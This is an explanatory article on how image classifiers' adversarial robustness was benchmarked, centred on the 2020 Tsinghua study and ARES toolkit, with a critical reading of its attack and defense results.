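# Adversarial robustness benchmarking at Tsinghua University and the ARES platform

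## How the robustness of image classifiers was tested before 2020

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) reported a large comparative test of this ability in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "dog" or "truck" to a picture. The team, from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the company RealAI, released its software as RealSafe, which later became the toolkit ARES (Adversarial Robustness Evaluation for Safety). Over the previous six years or so, researchers, many of them at Google, MIT and Berkeley, had invented attacks, proposed defenses, and repeatedly found that those defenses had been poorly tested.

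### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a network that sorts pictures into ImageNet categories, labeled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the later review *Adversarial Examples* (2018). The researchers then added a faint pattern, computed from the network itself, that shifted each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network labeled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference between the two.

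Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because neural networks are largely linear, meaning that they behave much like weighted sums of their inputs. This linearity alone is sufficient to produce adversarial examples when there are enough input values. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of *n* values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who moves every value by ε, each in the direction of its weight's sign, changes the sum by ε*mn*. This change grows with *n* even though each value still moves by only ε, so thousands of invisible alterations can change the sum greatly. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The attacker does not always need direct access to the digital file. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio showed adversarial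 pictures to an ImageNet classifier through a phone camera, and it still misclassified very many of them.

### Threat models

A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) asked every defense paper to state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. They argued that without one, a paper's claim would be either impossible to refute by experiment or refuted by almost any experiment.

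An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) still preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, because many of its classes are nearly identical and getting a classifier to label a German shepherd as a Doberman proves little.

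Tests usually limit the size of the change an attacker may make to an image. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An 8-bit image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every color value by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few values or spread it across many. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 color values. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change one of those values from 0 to 255 or shift all of them by a little under 5 levels.

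Carlini and colleagues called norm-bounded budgets a highly limited model of real attackers, who don't have to keep their changes within any norm. They still defended the budgets as precise, and argued that a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

The attacker's knowledge varies more. In a white-box attack the attacker uses the model's parameters and gradients. Black-box attackers have no access to the parameters, and the 2020 Tsinghua paper sorts them by what they do have:

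- A transfer-based attacker trains a substitute model, makes adversarial examples for it, and relies on the fact that many of them also fool the target.
- A score-based attacker can send pictures to the target and read its output probabilities, from which it is possible to estimate a gradient.
- A decision-based attacker sees only the predicted class, and can search along the boundary where the label flips.

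Carlini and colleagues wrote that a white-box attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 usually takes fewer than 100 or 1,000 iterations, while it is not unusual for a black-box attack to take more than 100,000 queries. They also held that a defense should be secure even when the attacker knows exactly how it works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century.

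### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Let *x* be a picture, *y* its true label, *C* the classifier and *J* the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. An untargeted attacker can pose the task in two ways. One is to fix the budget and make the loss as large as possible:

$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x':\ \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} J(x', y)$$

The other is to look for the smallest change that succeeds:

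$$x^{adv} = \arg\min_{x':\ C(x') \ne y} \|x'-x\|_p$$

Robust accuracy, the quantity a tester would like to know, is the share of the *N* test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x_i\|_p \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

Robust accuracy is hard to measure exactly because it depends on every allowed change to a picture. With a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can take up to 17 levels, which makes roughly 10^3780 candidates for a single picture. Random sampling is no substitute. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. They describe the exact figure as computable in theory but usually intractable in practice. Mathematical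 proofs can sometimes establish that no adversarial example exists near a given picture, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. In 2019, however, such proofs mostly required networks designed for the purpose, and the robustness they could guarantee was often far smaller than what the best unproven defenses appeared to have.

Testers measure a classifier's robustness by attacking it. If an attack succeeds on a picture, the classifier is not robust on that picture. If it fails, another perturbation within the same budget might still have worked. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore equal to or higher than the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave it much higher. Researchers who test their own defense with a weak attack can thus overstate its robustness unintentionally. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues,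 2017) cites a paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 after testing against a single one-step attack. That cannot be the robust accuracy, because an attacker who may change every value by 0.5 can turn any picture uniform gray, and then no classifier can do better than guess.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

Most white-box attacks start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one number for each color value in the image. The number is positive if raising that value increases the loss and negative if lowering it does.

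The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced along with the panda, computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction of its sign:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

FGSM would find the best perturbation within the budget if the loss were a linear function of the image. It is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier, and raised that classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the task of telling handwritten 3s from 7s. The loss of a deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget. Carlini and Wagner remarked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the design of FGSM favors speed over finding the best perturbation.

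The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. After every step it clips the picture back into the allowed range around the original:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\big)\big\}$$

If the color value is again 120 and the budget is 8 levels, FGSM changes it to 128 or 112 in one step. BIM, with steps of 2 levels, might change it to 122, then recalculate the slope and move it to 124, or back to 120 if the slope has changed sign. If a step would take the value past 128, BIM sets it to 128.

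Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form Mądry and colleagues made standard, is the basic iterative method (BIM) started from a random point within the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) found the name confusing because the starting point is the only difference between the two methods. Using random starts, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that there might be isolated points with higher loss that such attacks would not find.

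Other attacks look for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier wrong. The best known, by Carlini and Wagner, minimizes the sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that shrinks as the classifier gets closer to a wrong answer.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the same attacks to generate adversarial examples during training, and the model learns from them. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on handwritten digits, giving clean and attacked pictures equal weight, and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues later found that with large budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples can simply learn the restricted set of pictures that FGSM produces, and then shows no robustness to PGD.

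They recast the whole matter as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ and the perturbation δ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch, then updates the parameters on the results. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8, so every update needs seven extra gradient computations. The training also lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Small networks failed to learn the task at all and gave every picture the same label.

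Their results for this one CIFAR-10 network, always at the same budget of 8 levels, illustrate the upper-bound argument well.

| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, made on a normally trained copy | transfer-based | 85.6% |
| FGSM, made on an independently trained robust copy | transfer-based | 67.0% |
| PGD with 7 steps, made on the same robust copy | transfer-based | 64.2% |
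| FGSM | white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD with 7 steps | white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD with 20 steps | white-box | 45.8% |

Testing only with white-box FGSM would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points, and testing only with adversarial examples transferred from a normally trained model would have revealed almost no weakness. The 45.8% figure is also an upper bound, since a stronger attack could lower it.

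### Obfuscated gradients

Some defenses withstand gradient attacks because they deprive the attacker of a useful gradient, without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues called this obfuscated gradients. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable step, random because the defense makes random choices each time it runs, or extremely small or large because the defense chains together a very long computation.

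For missing gradients they proposed BPDA, short for Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Suppose the defense cleans each picture with a function *g*, such as JPEG compression, before passing it to the classifier *f*. The function *g* has no useful derivative, but its output closely resembles its input. The attacker therefore runs the real *g* on the way forward and treats it as if it did nothing on the way back:

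$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The approximate gradient makes each attack step slightly inaccurate, but more iterations compensate for this. If the non-differentiable part of a defense changes its input, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) can replace that part with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. This method was used against thermometer encoding, a defense that turns each color value into a string of ones and zeros (0.66 becomes 1111110000). Without adversarial training, the defense had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, which BPDA reduced to 0%. With adversarial training, BPDA reduced accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

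For random gradients the answer was EOT, Expectation over Transformation. If the defense applies a random transformation *t*, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

One defense randomly resized each ImageNet picture and padded it with a random border. The classifier kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its inventors tried, and they dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack using expectation over transformation (EOT), which reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

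Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They could not weaken the claims of the other two, which were both forms of adversarial training.

They also said that testers should be suspicious if one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, and a larger budget should never make an attack less successful.

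### Testing practice by 2019

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a guide to testing based on this experience. They mainly called for adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defense being tested. Running existing attacks with default settings was not enough, they wrote, because those attacks had been developed against older defenses. They advised testers to check that doubling the number of iterations did not change the results, and to count a defense as failing on an image if any attack in the set succeeded. They also recommended plotting accuracy against perturbation budget, mainly as a diagnostic, because a curve that does not reach zero accuracy at large budgets suggests that the attack is broken. Robustness curves were thus established advice before the Tsinghua group made them its main measure. The group would also plot accuracy against the attacker's effort,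 although Athalye and colleagues had argued that a defense is no more robust than another merely because it takes ten times longer to attack.

The guide included a warning that its checklist was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it blindly could do harm. This is sound advice for studying a single defense, but it is hard to apply to dozens of models at once because each adaptive attack requires its own research. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how much work it took to evaluate thirteen defenses one at a time, which meant reading each paper for possible weak points and revising the attack after each attempt. The Tsinghua benchmark and AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, appeared in 2020 as more standardized ways to test robustness.

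### The Tsinghua group

Jun Zhu and Hang Su, the corresponding authors of the 2020 benchmark, worked in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology with Yinpeng Dong, its first author, and Tianyu Pang. The group was already known for attacks as much as for defenses. Zhu, Dong, Pang and three colleagues entered a 2017 competition as team TSAIL, which Google Brain organized at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). According to Kurakin and colleagues, the team placed first in all three tracks: untargeted attack, targeted attack and defense. Their attack added momentum to BIM, carrying over part of the earlier gradients at each step so that the result transferred better to unknown models. Su co-authored the fuller paper on it. Their defense used a second network to remove the perturbation before classification. It correctly labeled 95.3% of the attacked images, averaged across all attacks,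 but only 11.8% under the most damaging attack. The defense with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th because the organizers ranked entries by average accuracy.

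## The Tsinghua benchmark of 2020: attacks, defenses and results

The Tsinghua team wanted to test many defenses against many attacks under the same conditions, because most defense papers tried only a few attacks and most attack papers only a few defenses. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) appeared as a preprint in December 2019, and its final version at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2020. The team ran 15 attacks against 16 models: eight CIFAR-10 classifiers, tested on all 10,000 test images, and eight ImageNet classifiers, tested on 1,000 randomly chosen validation images. The tests covered untargeted and targeted attacks, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, and all four kinds of attacker access. For targeted attacks, the team picked a wrong label at random as the target for each image.

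### DEEPSEC and Carlini's critique

Ling and colleagues had attempted such a comparison earlier with DEEPSEC, a platform for systematically evaluating attacks and defenses, which they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) called its results "fundamentally flawed and misleading". He also presented the critique as a poster at the same conference.

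His main complaint was that DEEPSEC never attacked the defenses directly. It generated adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them. The DEEPSEC paper described this as a white-box test, but it was a transfer attack without queries, which can make a weak defense look strong.

DEEPSEC also scored each defense by its average accuracy over all attacks, although an attacker would use whichever attack works best. According to Carlini, a DEEPSEC score of 60% meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% of the time, and otherwise ℓ0, which counts the changed values) and then picked a random attack for that norm.

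DEEPSEC's code also contained errors. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time at a budget of 0.3, while Carlini's version succeeded 66% of the time against the same model. DEEPSEC's adversarial training used a small network, mixed clean images into the training data and stopped after 20 passes through it instead of 83. This may be why it ranked a weak form of adversarial training above the PGD-based one. Some of its budgets were as large as 0.6, enough to turn any picture gray. In one of its tables, an attack succeeded less often at 0.6 than at 0.2, which is impossible for a properly run attack.

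In the appendix to their paper, Dong and colleagues cited this critique and wrote that they had tried to avoid three of the faults. They attacked each defense directly, with methods suited to each kind of access. They used the original code and trained models released by each defense's inventors, which removed the risk of training a defense badly. They plotted the results of each attack as a separate curve instead of averaging them.

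Carlini's objection to missing error bars still applies to the Tsinghua study, whose main CIFAR-10 table has none even though several of the attacks and one of the defenses use randomness. He had also objected to testing defenses outside the conditions they were designed for without disclosing it. The Tsinghua team did test outside those conditions, but it listed each defense's intended threat model and explained in the preprint that the aim was not to contradict earlier results.

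### The models

The selected defenses fell into five overlapping categories. Robust training changes how the network learns, input transformation processes the picture before it reaches the network, and randomization adds noise to the picture or the network. An ensemble combines several predictions, and a certified defense comes with a proof that no attack within a set limit on changes to the picture can succeed.

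| Dataset | Model | Type of defense | Designed for | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | none | – | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD-AT | adversarial training with PGD | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepDefense | robust training | ℓ2 | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | adversarial training | ℓ∞, 0.031 | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convex | certified robust training | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 66.3% |
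| CIFAR-10 | JPEG | input transformation | any | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | RSE | randomization and ensemble | ℓ2 | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ADP | ensemble | any | 94.1% |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | none | – | 78.0% |
| ImageNet | Ens-AT | adversarial training | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 73.5% |
| ImageNet | ALP | adversarial training | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 49.0% |
| ImageNet | FD | adversarial training with denoising layers | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 64.3% |
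| ImageNet | JPEG | input transformation | any | 77.3% |
| ImageNet | Bit-Red | input transformation | any | 61.8% |
| ImageNet | R&P | randomization of the input | any | 77.0% |
| ImageNet | RandMix | certified randomization of the input | any | 52.4% |

The benchmark used released models, which are harder to compare because they differ in much more than their defenses. DeepDefense is a five-layer network, PGD-AT and TRADES are far larger, and ADP combines three networks of 110 layers each. A difference between two models' results can therefore come from the network as well as the defense, so the benchmark is better read as a comparison of 16 particular models than of 16 defense methods.

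Earlier attacks had already broken several of these defenses. Athalye and colleagues, for instance, had reduced the accuracy of R&P (random resizing and padding) to 0.0%. Dong and colleagues included such defenses to test them against attackers with less access.

For the white-box tests, the Tsinghua researchers used BPDA against defenses with no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression, and EOT against those with random gradients. They wrote that the white-box attacks could then identify the models' worst-case robustness, but their results don't support this.

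### The attacks

The count of 15 includes three methods twice, once with white-box access and once as transfer attacks, so there are 12 distinct methods.

| Attacker's access | Attacks |
|---|---|
| White-box | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DeepFool, C&W |
| Transfer-based | FGSM, BIM, MIM, DIM |
| Score-based | ZOO, NES, SPSA, NATTACK |
| Decision-based | Boundary, Evolutionary |

MIM, the Tsinghua group's attack from the 2017 competition, adds momentum to BIM. DIM also randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing each gradient, so that the perturbation depends less on the details of the substitute model. DeepFool and C&W (Carlini and Wagner's attack) search for the smallest perturbation that works. The two decision-based attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move toward the original picture while keeping the label wrong. The team left out PGD because it is very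 similar to BIM and often performs about the same.

White-box BIM took 20 steps, each 15% of the perturbation budget. Score-based attacks could make at most 20,000 queries per image. Each attack used the same settings against every defense, and the team left the effect of those settings to future work. Keeping the settings fixed turned out to matter a good deal for the randomized defenses.

A score-based attacker has to work out a useful direction from the model's output scores alone. ZOO does this one color value at a time: it raises the value a little, lowers it a little, and compares the scores. On a CIFAR-10 picture, a complete gradient would take 6,144 queries. NES (natural evolution strategies) changes all the values at once along random directions. It draws *q* random vectors *u* and computes

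$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{J(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)-J(x-\sigma u_i,\,y)}{2\sigma}\,u_i$$

Here *J* is the gap between the true label's score and the best score of any other label, which the attacker wants to shrink. Each term measures how much *J* changes along one random direction, and the average approximates the gradient. The attacker then takes steps as in BIM. SPSA does the same with random vectors of +1s and −1s. The team set *q* to 100 and σ to 0.001, so each step used 200 queries and the attacker could take about 100 steps. At that σ, a typical NES probe shifts each color value by about a quarter of one brightness level.

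NATTACK came from Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, who wanted a single black-box attack that would work against many defenses without being tailored to each. Where NES estimates the slope at a single picture, NATTACK looks for a whole region in which most pictures fool the model. It represents this region by a bell-shaped probability distribution with mean μ. In each round it draws *b* random vectors *z*, turns each into a picture within the budget, queries the model for the losses, and rescales these to have mean zero and standard deviation one. It then shifts μ toward the draws that did best:

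$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \frac{\eta}{b\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\hat{f}_i\, z_i$$

In this formula η is the step size and the *f* terms are the rescaled losses, which are low when the model is close to a mistake. The update resembles the one in NES, but the samples are spread over a much wider range, and each is already within the budget when the model scores it. NATTACK also smooths over abrupt changes in the network's output. Li and colleagues argued that such changes, which a defense can cause, make it hard for NES to get the fairly accurate gradient it needs.

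### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 under untargeted attacks. The first four attack columns are white-box, and the last three are score-based.

| Model | FGSM | BIM | MIM | DeepFool | BIM, transferred | NES | SPSA | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 56.0% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 56.5% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
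| DeepDefense | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 60.6% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| Convex | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 32.9% | 56.7% | 44.0% | 39.7% | 33.1% |
| JPEG | 31.2% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 58.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| RSE | 29.0% | 23.5% | 25.1% | 35.9% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% |
| ADP | 56.0% | 12.2% | 16.7% | 28.7% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% |

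The two adversarially trained models were the most robust under white-box attack. Under BIM, TRADES kept 56.8% accuracy and PGD-AT kept 48.3%. Convex came next at 34.3%, although it was trained for a perturbation budget only a quarter as large. The undefended ResNet-56 fell to 0%.

ADP trains three networks to make different predictions for the wrong labels, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool all three. Under FGSM, it matched PGD-AT's accuracy of 56.0%. It also had higher clean accuracy and used no adversarial training, so it would have looked like the better defense in a test with FGSM alone. Under BIM, its accuracy was only 12.2%.

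Dong and colleagues drew five findings from the full results. One is that the ranking of two defenses can change with the budget or the number of attack steps, as it does for TRADES and PGD-AT. This became their main argument for robustness curves. The other four findings concern adversarial training, randomization, input transformations and transfer attacks. In the preprint, they added that new results might strengthen or falsify the findings, but this warning is not in the conference version.

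### Did the white-box attacks find the worst case?

In this table, NATTACK, a score-based attack, often did more damage than BIM, a white-box attack. A well-run white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a score-based one, because it has access to the same information and more. NATTACK reduced the accuracy of TRADES to 55.8%, one point lower than BIM did, and that of ADP to 2.4%, compared with 12.2% under BIM. It also beat BIM on Convex and JPEG. Both attacks reduced ResNet-56 and DeepDefense to zero, and BIM did better only on PGD-AT and RSE.

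These gaps give a lower bound on how many adversarial examples BIM missed. Among the 10,000 test images, NATTACK found adversarial examples within the same budget for at least about 100 that TRADES still classified correctly under BIM. For ADP, it found them for at least about 980. Athalye and colleagues had listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a sign of obfuscated gradients, and ADP's result looks like such a case. The team adapted its attacks only when a defense's gradients were missing or random. ADP's gradients are neither, so the team tested it with ordinary BIM and did not design an attack for its particular weaknesses.

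PGD-AT's figure also seems slightly too high. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% for their network under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, compared with 48.3% here under 20 steps of BIM. Both networks have a clean accuracy of 87.3%, and the Tsinghua team used released models, so they are probably the same network. If so, leaving out PGD made the benchmark overstate the robustness of its best-known defense by about 2.5 points. This error is small, but larger than the one-point gap between BIM and NATTACK on TRADES.

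Carlini and colleagues had advised counting an image as a failure for the defense if any attack in the set succeeds on it. The main table instead reports each attack separately. The lowest accuracy in each row is therefore only an upper bound on the combined accuracy, since different attacks may succeed on different images. The broad ordering still holds, because no plausible correction would bring ADP or JPEG close to TRADES.

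### Adversarial training under a different norm

The team found that adversarial training with PGD gave the most robust models, and that models trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also more robust than the others under ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ2 result is not obvious, because the ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 had a budget of 1.0 and could concentrate it in a few color values, which training at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 doesn't cover. Even perfect robustness to ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 would guarantee robustness only to ℓ2 changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Any protection between 0.03 and 1.0 must come from something more general that the models learned.

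This finding is limited because the benchmark included few strong defenses to compare at ℓ2. DeepDefense and RSE were designed for that norm, but DeepDefense is a tiny network. The result shows that ℓ∞ training helps more under ℓ2 than these alternatives do. The benchmark had no model adversarially trained against ℓ2 attacks, so it doesn't show how much better such a model would be.

Other researchers have reached the same view of adversarial training in general. A few months before the Tsinghua benchmark, Li and colleagues tested 13 defenses with NATTACK and concluded that adversarial training remained one of the best. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) still described it as the defense that researchers considered most effective. They shared the Tsinghua team's reservations about the computation that training requires and the loss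 of clean accuracy. Compared with the undefended ResNet-56, PGD-AT loses 5 points of clean accuracy and TRADES almost 8. Qin and colleagues argued that these drawbacks outweigh the benefit when attackers can only query a company's model, and that such a company should consider adding noise instead.

### Randomization and query attacks

Random self-ensemble (RSE) injects random noise into the network and averages the predictions over many draws. Its accuracy depended heavily on the attack. BIM, with white-box access and expected gradients, cut it from 86.1% to 23.5%. NATTACK cut it to 48.6%, while NES cut it only to 79.7%, 13 points above the accuracy of TRADES under NES.

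The contrast is even greater in the median perturbation each attack needed to fool RSE. For half of the pictures, NES had to change color values by 0.293 or more, about 75 of the 255 levels. The median for NATTACK was 0.031, about 8 levels. Both attacks targeted the same model, so the difference comes entirely from the attacks.

Dong and colleagues explained that random predictions make the estimated gradients useless. As a hypothetical example, take their setting of σ = 0.001 and suppose the gap *J* rises along some direction *u* with a slope of 5. The results of the two NES queries for that direction should differ by 5 × 0.002 = 0.01. If the defense's noise shifts one of the results by 0.1, NES divides that shift by 0.002 too, which adds an error of 50, ten times the true slope. The estimate is then 55 or −45, depending on the sign of the noise. Averaging 100 such directions reduces the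 error, but not nearly enough to make the estimate useful.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) gives the same explanation and extends it to decision-based attacks. These attacks work close to the boundary between two labels, where a little noise can flip the predicted label and misdirect the search. The Tsinghua team had also found RSE more resistant than the other defenses to both decision-based attacks it tested.

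This protection depends on how large the attacker's probes are. Qin and colleagues studied a defense that simply adds Gaussian noise of size ν to every query, against an attacker whose own probes have size μ. For an attack that estimates gradients, they proved an upper bound on the expected number of queries that grows with

$$\left(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}\right)^{2}$$

When the defender's noise is the same size as the attacker's, the upper bound on the number of queries an attack needs is about 6 times as high as with no defensive noise. When the defender's noise is ten times larger, the bound is about 230 times as high. An attack may still need far fewer queries than the bound. In the experiments, equal noise gave no real protection, and NES almost never failed when both sizes were 0.01. The researchers criticized earlier work for ignoring this possibility and so overestimating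 how well small noise protects a model.

The Tsinghua team's NES probes had a size of 0.001, ten times smaller than that, while Qin and colleagues describe RSE's noise as large. The 79.7% therefore probably reflects attack settings poorly suited to RSE. NATTACK's samples can differ from the original picture by up to the full budget of 8 levels, so RSE's noise masks them less easily. The 48.6% under NATTACK is more informative but may still be too high, since Li and colleagues allowed the attack up to 600 rounds of 300 samples, or 180,000 evaluations per picture, nine times the Tsinghua limit.

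An attacker can't enlarge the probes indefinitely, however. When Qin and colleagues raised the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 in tests on ImageNet, the failure rate of NES rose from 5.1% to 22.8%, because large probes no longer measure the local slope. The attacker can also send the same picture many times and average the scores. But the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats, so cutting it by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many queries. Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging gives the attacker only limited help.

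Randomization adds noise that slows down an attacker who can only send queries. How much depends on the size of the noise relative to the probes. The noise also lowers clean accuracy somewhat. But adversarial examples still exist. White-box BIM found them for most of the pictures RSE had classified correctly, and an attacker who obtained the model's parameters could do the same.

Slowing the attacker down may be worthwhile for a service that keeps its parameters secret and limits queries. Noise can also be combined with adversarial training. Qin and colleagues reported that it raised an adversarially trained model's accuracy by up to 23.1% under Square, a strong score-based attack. Researchers are still looking for better versions, for example in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

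### Results on ImageNet

Dong and colleagues published the ImageNet results as curves, without a table like the one for CIFAR-10. For tests with a fixed perturbation budget, they used 16/255 for ℓ∞, twice the CIFAR-10 value. The ImageNet models take images of different sizes, so for ℓ2 they divided the perturbation's norm by the square root of the number of color values in the image. They set the limit on this normalized distance at √0.001, a root-mean-square change of about 8 on the 0–255 color scale.

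FD did best against white-box attacks. It adds denoising layers to a 152-layer network and trains with PGD, so the team took its result as evidence that PGD-based adversarial training also works on ImageNet. This is reasonable, but FD is the only model of the eight with that network and those layers, so the benchmark can't show how much the network, the layers and the training each contributed. FD's clean accuracy was 64.3%, compared with 78.0% for the undefended Inception v3.

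The two randomized defenses, R&P and RandMix, were more accurate than the other defenses in most cases against score-based and decision-based attacks. This agrees with the RSE result on CIFAR-10 and is subject to the same doubt about the size of the NES probes.

JPEG compression and Bit-Red, which reduces the number of shades in each color, also improved on the undefended model. The team concluded that input transformations help slightly in general and sometimes a lot against query attacks, and suggested combining them with other defenses. The CIFAR-10 results give little support for the claim about query attacks. With JPEG, the model kept 2.1% accuracy under NES and SPSA and none under NATTACK, and its clean accuracy was about 12 points lower than that of the undefended ResNet-56. The median perturbation NES needed was also smaller with JPEG (0.001) than for ResNet-56 alone (0.004), so by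 this measure JPEG made the model less robust. Any benefit seems to be specific to ImageNet.

### Transfer attacks on the two datasets

The success of a transfer attack depends on the substitute model used to generate the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the team used TRADES as the substitute for attacking the other seven models and PGD-AT for attacking TRADES, because examples generated on the weaker models rarely fooled TRADES or PGD-AT. Li and colleagues had similarly found that most adversarial examples that fooled one defended network failed on the others.

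Even with these substitutes, transfer attacks separated the CIFAR-10 models poorly. Under transferred BIM, the undefended ResNet-56 kept 70.3% accuracy, while PGD-AT, one of the most robust models in the benchmark, kept 70.2%. This supports Carlini's complaint about DEEPSEC, which used only transfer attacks.

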